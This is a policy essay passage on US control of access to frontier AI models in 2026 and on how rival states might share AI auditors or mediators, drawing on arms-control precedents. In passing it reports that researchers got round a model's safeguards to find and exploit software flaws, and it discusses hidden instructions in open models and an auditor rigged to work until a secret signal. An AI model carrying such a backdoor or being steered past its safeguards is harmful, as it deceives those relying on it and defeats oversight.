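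Amodei has since written both in favour of a lead and about its dangers. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he argued that chip controls could leave only the United States and its allies with the strongest models, and that these countries might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warned that democratic governments and AI companies could also abuse powerful AI. He thought democracies should use it for defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. A country can seek both a lead and cooperation if the lead is a bargaining chip, but a rival may see only the attempt to stay ahead.

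### Who could use the strongest models in 2026

Anthropic began restricting access to its strongest model before any government told it to. In early April 2026, it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it had withheld from the public for fear of misuse. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, and the programme, Project Glasswing, let the organisations fix their own systems first. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) lists Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the first partners. According to Anthropic, the partners soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

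Forethought had predicted a year earlier that developers would keep advanced hacking abilities from the public for safety reasons, and Glasswing fits that prediction. The programme probably made important software safer, but it also gave a few large companies a tool their competitors lacked.

Anthropic turned to allies next, announcing in early June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of 14 countries from a person familiar with the matter. All are friendly to the United States, and they include France, Germany, India and Japan. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was due to become the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Although India was on the list, The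 Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reported in mid-June that Anthropic was still discussing the model with a handful of Indian organisations and had not yet shared it.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

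The letter gave no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. If that is right, foreign users could already get elsewhere what the order kept from them, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that claim.

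The government restored access in stages, as the table shows.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the less restricted version | Who could use the public version |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) | No public version |
| 9 June | A small number of Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) | Everyone (Fable 5) |
| 12 June | No customers (Mythos 5) | No customers (Fable 5) |
| 26 June | More than 100 approved American institutions (Mythos 5) | No customers (Fable 5) |
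| 1 July | Approved American organisations (Mythos 5) | Everyone (Fable 5) |

The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so foreign organisations that already had Mythos Preview could presumably go on using it.

*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the institutions approved on 26 June included major companies and government agencies. The Indian Express reported that their foreign employees could also use Mythos 5, while companies outside the approved list still needed a licence. On 30 June, the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for both models, but Anthropic was still working with the government on when its other American and foreign partners could have Mythos 5. The government therefore kept some influence over access after the formal controls ended.

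OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June under similar limits. At the government's request, the company delayed the full public launch and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with the government. Khaleej Times' *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) says the government validated the customers one by one. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". A lawyer for a free speech organisation complained that nobody knew how the government chose the companies that could use Mythos or why it excluded others.

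An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary system in which developers could offer the government their strongest models for up to 30 days before trusted partners got them. After the shutdown, Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, dedicated staff for joint research and computing power for testing. The likely order of access for such models was therefore the developer, the American government, approved partners and then everyone else. There were exceptions for close allies such as Britain, whose AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

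These were general and cyber-capable models, and the government restricted them on security grounds. The episode shows that the government controls access to the strongest American AI, but not that anyone used this control to dictate terms in a negotiation. The published accounts describe no demand on a foreign government in return for access. The clearest commitments came from Anthropic, which presented them as an extension of earlier cooperation. But Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse, because it needed the government's permission to sell its main product.

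The conflict also makes it harder to speak of a single American leader. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by putting it on a national security blacklist. Later, the company wanted to sell Fable 5 worldwide, but the government stopped it. Such disagreements might restrain a leader, since a government needs the developer's cooperation to exploit an AI lead. But the June order took effect at once, so the developer may not be able to resist for long.

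### How excluded governments responded

The European Commission asked for cooperation and said that Europe should depend less on American technology. It said it was still working out how the shutdown affected European users, and that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote on 15 June that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (News.at, *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026). She also urged the EU to act quickly to reduce its dependence on foreign technology (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026).

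European researchers disagree about how to do this. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin says Europe needs its own capable models because the United States can switch its models off at any time. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for joint investment on the scale of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade.

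In bargaining terms, Rieck and Kutyniok want to improve Europe's outside option, so that losing access would hurt less. Röttger wants to make cutting Europe off more damaging to the United States. His approach could work sooner, but only if Washington believed that Europe would carry out a threat that would probably also hurt Europe's economy. Building models would take years. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says that Mistral, the leading French developer, has fallen far behind, and that Europe lacks enough large data centres and power stations.

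The restrictions could also weaken the American lead. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, warned that the longer American companies lacked a way to release new models widely, the more likely China would be to catch up. European customers who fear another shutdown have some reason to choose an open-weight model, even a weaker one, because nobody else can switch off a copy they run themselves.

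The June order lasted only 18 days, though, so no one needed a substitute for long. In its account of how the order ended, Anthropic describes work with the American government and companies such as Amazon, and mentions no European government.

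## Does sharing the tools change the result?

Sharing is weak when the leader can withdraw access. In June 2026, the American government cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5, and they regained access only because it reversed its decision. Sharing is stronger if each rival builds its own tool, the leader hands its tool over, or both use one that they govern together. Arms control has a precedent for each of these, and the precedents suggest that sharing can help rivals agree if the follower can rely on the tool without trusting the leader. Applying this to AI is an argument by analogy, supported by some design proposals. No rival states are known to have shared an AI system for bargaining or verification.

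### Each side builds its own

On 26 May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements. One limited each country's missile defences to two areas, and the other limited their long-range missile forces (U.S. State Department's *211. Editorial Note*). Each country would check the other's compliance with its own "national technical means", a euphemism mainly for spy satellites. Neither agreement allowed inspectors onto the other side's territory.

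By then, both countries had been flying such satellites for over a decade, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*. The first successful American satellite took photographs in August 1960. By 1968, American analysts were confident enough to report that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, later said that such confidence had allowed President Richard Nixon to enter the talks.

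Each government built its own satellites, so it didn't have to worry that its rival had rigged them, but the rival could still blind or deceive them. Both sides therefore promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal things from them, although neither had to change its existing building practices (text reprinted in Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Each side needed this agreement as well as its own satellites.

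The agreements could cover only what the satellites could observe. American negotiators considered banning tests of missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Colonel Lew Allen, an official in the American satellite programme, could not find a verifiable definition of such a test, because American spy satellites returned their film to Earth in capsules that looked too much like warheads from a distance. Another obstacle was that the United States was already developing these missiles and wanted to keep them. The agreements put no limit on multiple warheads, and both countries later deployed thousands of them.

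In 1969, Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, proposed an open satellite solely to verify a treaty. A government that caught a violation with a secret satellite might be unable to show its evidence, but it could show pictures from the open one. The US government did not adopt the idea. A state that caught a violation with a secret AI auditor could also have difficulty showing its evidence.

The treaty on missile defence lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in June 2002 (Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*).

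A follower in AI could similarly build its own forecasting system or negotiating delegate, probably within months if current lags are a guide. An auditor is different because it has to see records or computers inside the other country, whereas a satellite can photograph a missile silo without anyone's permission. Even with excellent auditors, two rivals would still have to let each other's machines in, and each would worry about what other information the machines were collecting.

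### The leader hands it over

In the 1980s, President Ronald Reagan wanted to build a defence against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The Soviet Union worried that the United States could then strike first without fear of retaliation. Reagan replied that SDI was purely defensive and that he would share it.

The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not believe Reagan. At their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, he pointed out that the United States would not share even oil-well equipment or milking machines with his country. Reagan's adviser Jack Matlock later recalled this version (Mother Jones, 2010). At the time, the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot* quoted a similar newspaper account, in which Gorbachev said, "You don't even share oil and gas technology with us."

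He had other reasons for doubt. SDI did not exist yet, so Soviet engineers had nothing to examine. Under the final American proposal, the two countries would have kept to the missile defence treaty for ten years while eliminating their ballistic missiles, and either could then have deployed defences. The Soviet Union would have had to give up its missiles before finding out whether the United States would share SDI. Reagan's term would have ended long before then, and his promise could not bind a later president. Mother Jones adds that the United States effectively abandoned the $44 billion project in the 1990s without establishing that it would work.

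The offer therefore didn't make an agreement possible, but its failure alone didn't cause the summit to collapse. The main dispute was over testing, which Gorbachev wanted to confine to laboratories. Politburo notes published by the National Security Archive show that within three weeks he had largely accepted Reagan's wording on research, too late for a deal. In 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles without sharing any missile defences. A leader may do better by narrowing the dispute than by promising a technology that the follower has no reason to expect to receive.

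### Both use the same system

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The two superpowers had failed to agree on how many inspections they would need to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. Scientists from both blocs began working on a shared seismic network in 1976 and ran several international trials. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, included a monitoring system of more than 300 stations around the world to detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and atmosphere, and traces of radioactive material.

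The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which shares the raw measurements and its own analysis with every member state. The centre reports what the stations recorded and leaves governments to judge whether a country has carried out a nuclear test. A government that distrusts the analysis can do its own, and a small country without satellites sees the same measurements as a great power. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was very small.

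The treaty has never entered into force, so members can't yet demand the on-site inspections it provides for. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Good shared verification made it possible to draft a complete ban but did not create the political will to bring it into force.

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let its members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. It limited the planes' cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. The country being observed could examine the plane and its sensors beforehand and send its own people on the flight. Any member could obtain copies of the images. The flights helped members check agreed limits on conventional forces in Europe, such as tanks and artillery, although the treaty itself set no limits on those forces.

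The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights over some areas. Russia left in December 2021, after failing to get assurances that the remaining members would not pass images of its territory to the United States. American critics of the treaty had argued that US satellites already took better pictures. A leader with a better private tool loses little by abandoning the shared one. Most European members had no comparable satellites and valued the flights more.

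### What makes an offer credible

The bargaining example can show why Reagan's offer failed. Suppose again that states A and B expect 50 and 30 units from fighting, and are considering an agreement that would give them 60 and 40. If A cheats unnoticed, B is left with 10. A has an auditor that would prevent this, and promises to give B a copy after they sign.

The copy protects B only if A delivers it, has not rigged it, and doesn't disable it later. If all three hold, B gets 40. Otherwise it gets 10. B will sign if it thinks the chance of all three is at least two-thirds, because 40 × ⅔ + 10 × ⅓ = 30. Suppose B is 80% confident of each, assuming the ones before it hold. The combined chance is then only 51%, so the agreement is worth about 25 to B. To make B sign, A would have to raise B's share to 49, which would leave A with 51, barely more than it expects from fighting.

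Now suppose B gets the copy before it signs and runs it on its own computers. Only the risk of rigging remains. With the same 80% confidence, the agreement is worth 34 to B, so it signs, and A keeps its full 60. This gives three conditions for a credible offer:

- the recipient can inspect the tool;
- it can keep using the tool if relations sour;
- it gets the tool before the terms are fixed.

Reagan's offer met none of the three conditions. National satellites met all of them, because each side had built its own. The test-ban network comes close, since members can analyse the raw data themselves and scientists had tried out the methods before the treaty existed. Open Skies let countries inspect the planes but left them dependent on others' continued cooperation. Crypto AG's customers kept the machines they had bought but would have been safer without them, which shows why inspection matters.

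The timing of sharing a negotiating tool matters even if B trusts A completely. In the first example of bargaining skill, A's better delegate raised A's share from 60 to 68 units. If B receives an equally good delegate after signing, it still has only 32 units. A leader that promises to share its delegate once a treaty is complete is therefore offering a tool it no longer needs for that treaty.

### Which AI designs would meet these conditions?

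A negotiating service that runs on the leader's servers can meet the condition about timing if the leader opens it early, but it doesn't meet the other conditions. The follower can't see what the service does with the follower's secrets, and the leader can end access at any time.

A better design would put the mediator on hardware that both sides can check. Forethought suggests that in high-stakes negotiations, cryptography and open code could replace trust in the mediator's operator. As a first project, it proposes proving what code is running on a computer in the same room as both parties. Certain chips can already isolate a program from the computer's owner and issue a signed statement of which program is running. But the signature depends on keys that the chip's maker controls, and researchers with physical access to such machines have repeatedly broken their protections. Chinese and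 American delegations would each have little reason to trust a chip made in the other's country with the worst terms they would accept.

Each side could build its own machine to run the mediator, and the two sides could accept only proposals that both machines produced. That would protect them against a rigged answer but not against a leak, because each machine would hold both sides' secrets. The method suits a tool that processes information both sides already share, such as an agreed set of satellite images.

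Open-weight models already meet two of the conditions. A follower can download one before talks begin, and nobody can switch it off. Both sides could choose the same model from a third country. A follower can examine the weights, test the model and retrain it, but none of this can yet rule out a hidden instruction. The best open models are also about four to six months behind the best closed ones, so a leader that shared an open model while privately using a better one would keep its lead.

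Rivals could also build an auditor together. Each would contribute engineers, test the result and hold an identical copy. Sealed rooms, tamper-evident equipment and models that can read huge collections of documents already exist, but there isn't yet an auditor that is reliable when a capable government forges the records. Forethought suggests starting with a system that tries to tell whether its environment is real or counterfeit, and with easier uses such as checking a company's finances for investors without showing them the accounts.

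Staged release could apply to any of these. Developers already release models in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but they or their government decide when each stage begins. A rival would need a schedule fixed in advance and something it could keep at every stage. The schedule would help only if the rival could see that the leader was bound by it.

| Design | Can the recipient inspect it? | Can the recipient keep it? | What is missing |
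|---|---|---|---|
| Service on the leader's servers | No | No | Nothing technical, as companies already sell such services |
| Mediator on checked hardware | The code, but the chip only partly | Yes, if it controls a machine | Security good enough for high stakes |
| Open-weight model | Yes, apart from hidden instructions | Yes | A way to rule out hidden instructions |
| Jointly built auditor | Yes | Yes, if each side has a copy | Reliability against forged records |
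| Staged release | Depends on the stage | Only what it has already received | A schedule that binds rivals |

Forethought expects diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than businesses. It recommends starting with low-stakes negotiations, where weaker security is acceptable and people can learn how the systems fail. That would also give a follower time to examine a tool before anything important depended on it.

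### What the leader gives up

One risk of sharing the tools is misuse. Forethought warns that tools for confidential coordination could help companies fix prices, criminals organise and plotters prepare a coup. The added risk depends on who receives the tool. A rival government can already plan in secret, so giving it an AI mediator adds less risk than publishing the model's weights, which would let anyone remove the safeguards. Forethought sees little potential for misuse in tools that help groups make decisions openly.

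The leader also loses leverage, because it can no longer demand something in return for access, as the United States did when Britain wanted its help with atomic energy. It gives up whatever its private delegate would have won in later negotiations, too. The leader loses least by sharing an auditor, because an auditor that others don't trust is of little use to it. But sharing an auditor also makes audits harder to refuse, because once both sides have a trusted way to prove their compliance, a leader that refuses looks as if it has something to hide.

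The largest risk of sharing may be that it improves the rival's general capabilities. Suppose A and B can't agree without a shared auditor, so A gets 50 and B gets 30, which is what each expects from fighting. With the auditor, they divide the surplus equally and get 60 and 40. But B also learns enough from the model beneath the auditor to raise its chance of winning a war by 5 percentage points. The bargaining range moves 5 units in B's favour, and A gets 55. If B's chance rises by 10 points, A gets 50, the same as without an agreement. If it rises by more than that, sharing leaves A worse off, however well the auditor works.

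### Sharing an auditor without its model

A leader would avoid most of that drawback if it could share the auditor without the general model it is built on. Older verification tools could be shared without exposing more sensitive technology. A seismometer in the test-ban network reveals nothing about how a country builds its spy satellites, and Open Skies deliberately limited its cameras to a lower quality than the best secret ones. Paine's open satellite would have protected secret satellites in the same way.

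Sharing a tool without sharing a general model should work for narrow tasks. A small program that counts chips in a data centre, or checks whether they are drawing enough power for a large training run, doesn't need the ability to negotiate or write software, so rivals could share all of its code. An AI auditor that searches confidential records for clever deception is much harder to separate from a general model, because it needs many of the same abilities as a good researcher or hacker.

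The leader could seal the auditing model inside a protected computer and let the follower see only its reports, but this would make the model harder for the follower to inspect. The follower could still test it by planting violations in sample records. If the model missed half of all violations at random, its chance of finding 20 out of 20 would be less than one in a million. But a government that wanted to cheat would probably build a model that worked perfectly until it received a secret signal, and this test would not expose it.

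A simpler solution is to build the auditor on a model the follower already has. If that model is openly available, the follower gains no capabilities beyond those from the audit training, and both sides can examine the model for as long as they like. The auditor would be weaker than the leader's best system and might miss a violation that system had helped to hide. It could still be good enough for treaties about things that are hard to disguise, such as the size of a data centre, just as the satellites of 1972 were good enough to count missile silos.

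### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese leaders have started talking about AI risks, but as far as is publicly known, they have not discussed sharing tools like these. After the two countries' September 2026 summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

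On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a modest but credible way to share tools, because a government can read a testing method, try it on its own models and keep it if the talks collapse. The risk is that a test for a dangerous ability can also show a developer how to improve that ability or hide it.

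Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement he described goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it did not appear in any written statement after the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports Xi saying more generally that AI should always remain under human control. The published accounts don't make clear whether officials have held a separate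 session of the dialogue.

Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Satellites can't verify compliance, because a strike looks the same from above whether an officer or a program approved it. An auditor would have to examine each side's command systems, which armed forces are especially reluctant to show a rival. The understanding may still be useful without verification if both governments fear losing control of their own weapons, since each then has its own reason to comply.

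The United States and China are still competing while they talk. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued new restrictions on remote access to chips, which China opposed. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead. If Washington offered China an American-built auditor now, Chinese officials could doubt the offer because of the chip restrictions, much as Gorbachev doubted that the United States would share missile defences when it would not share even milking machines. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
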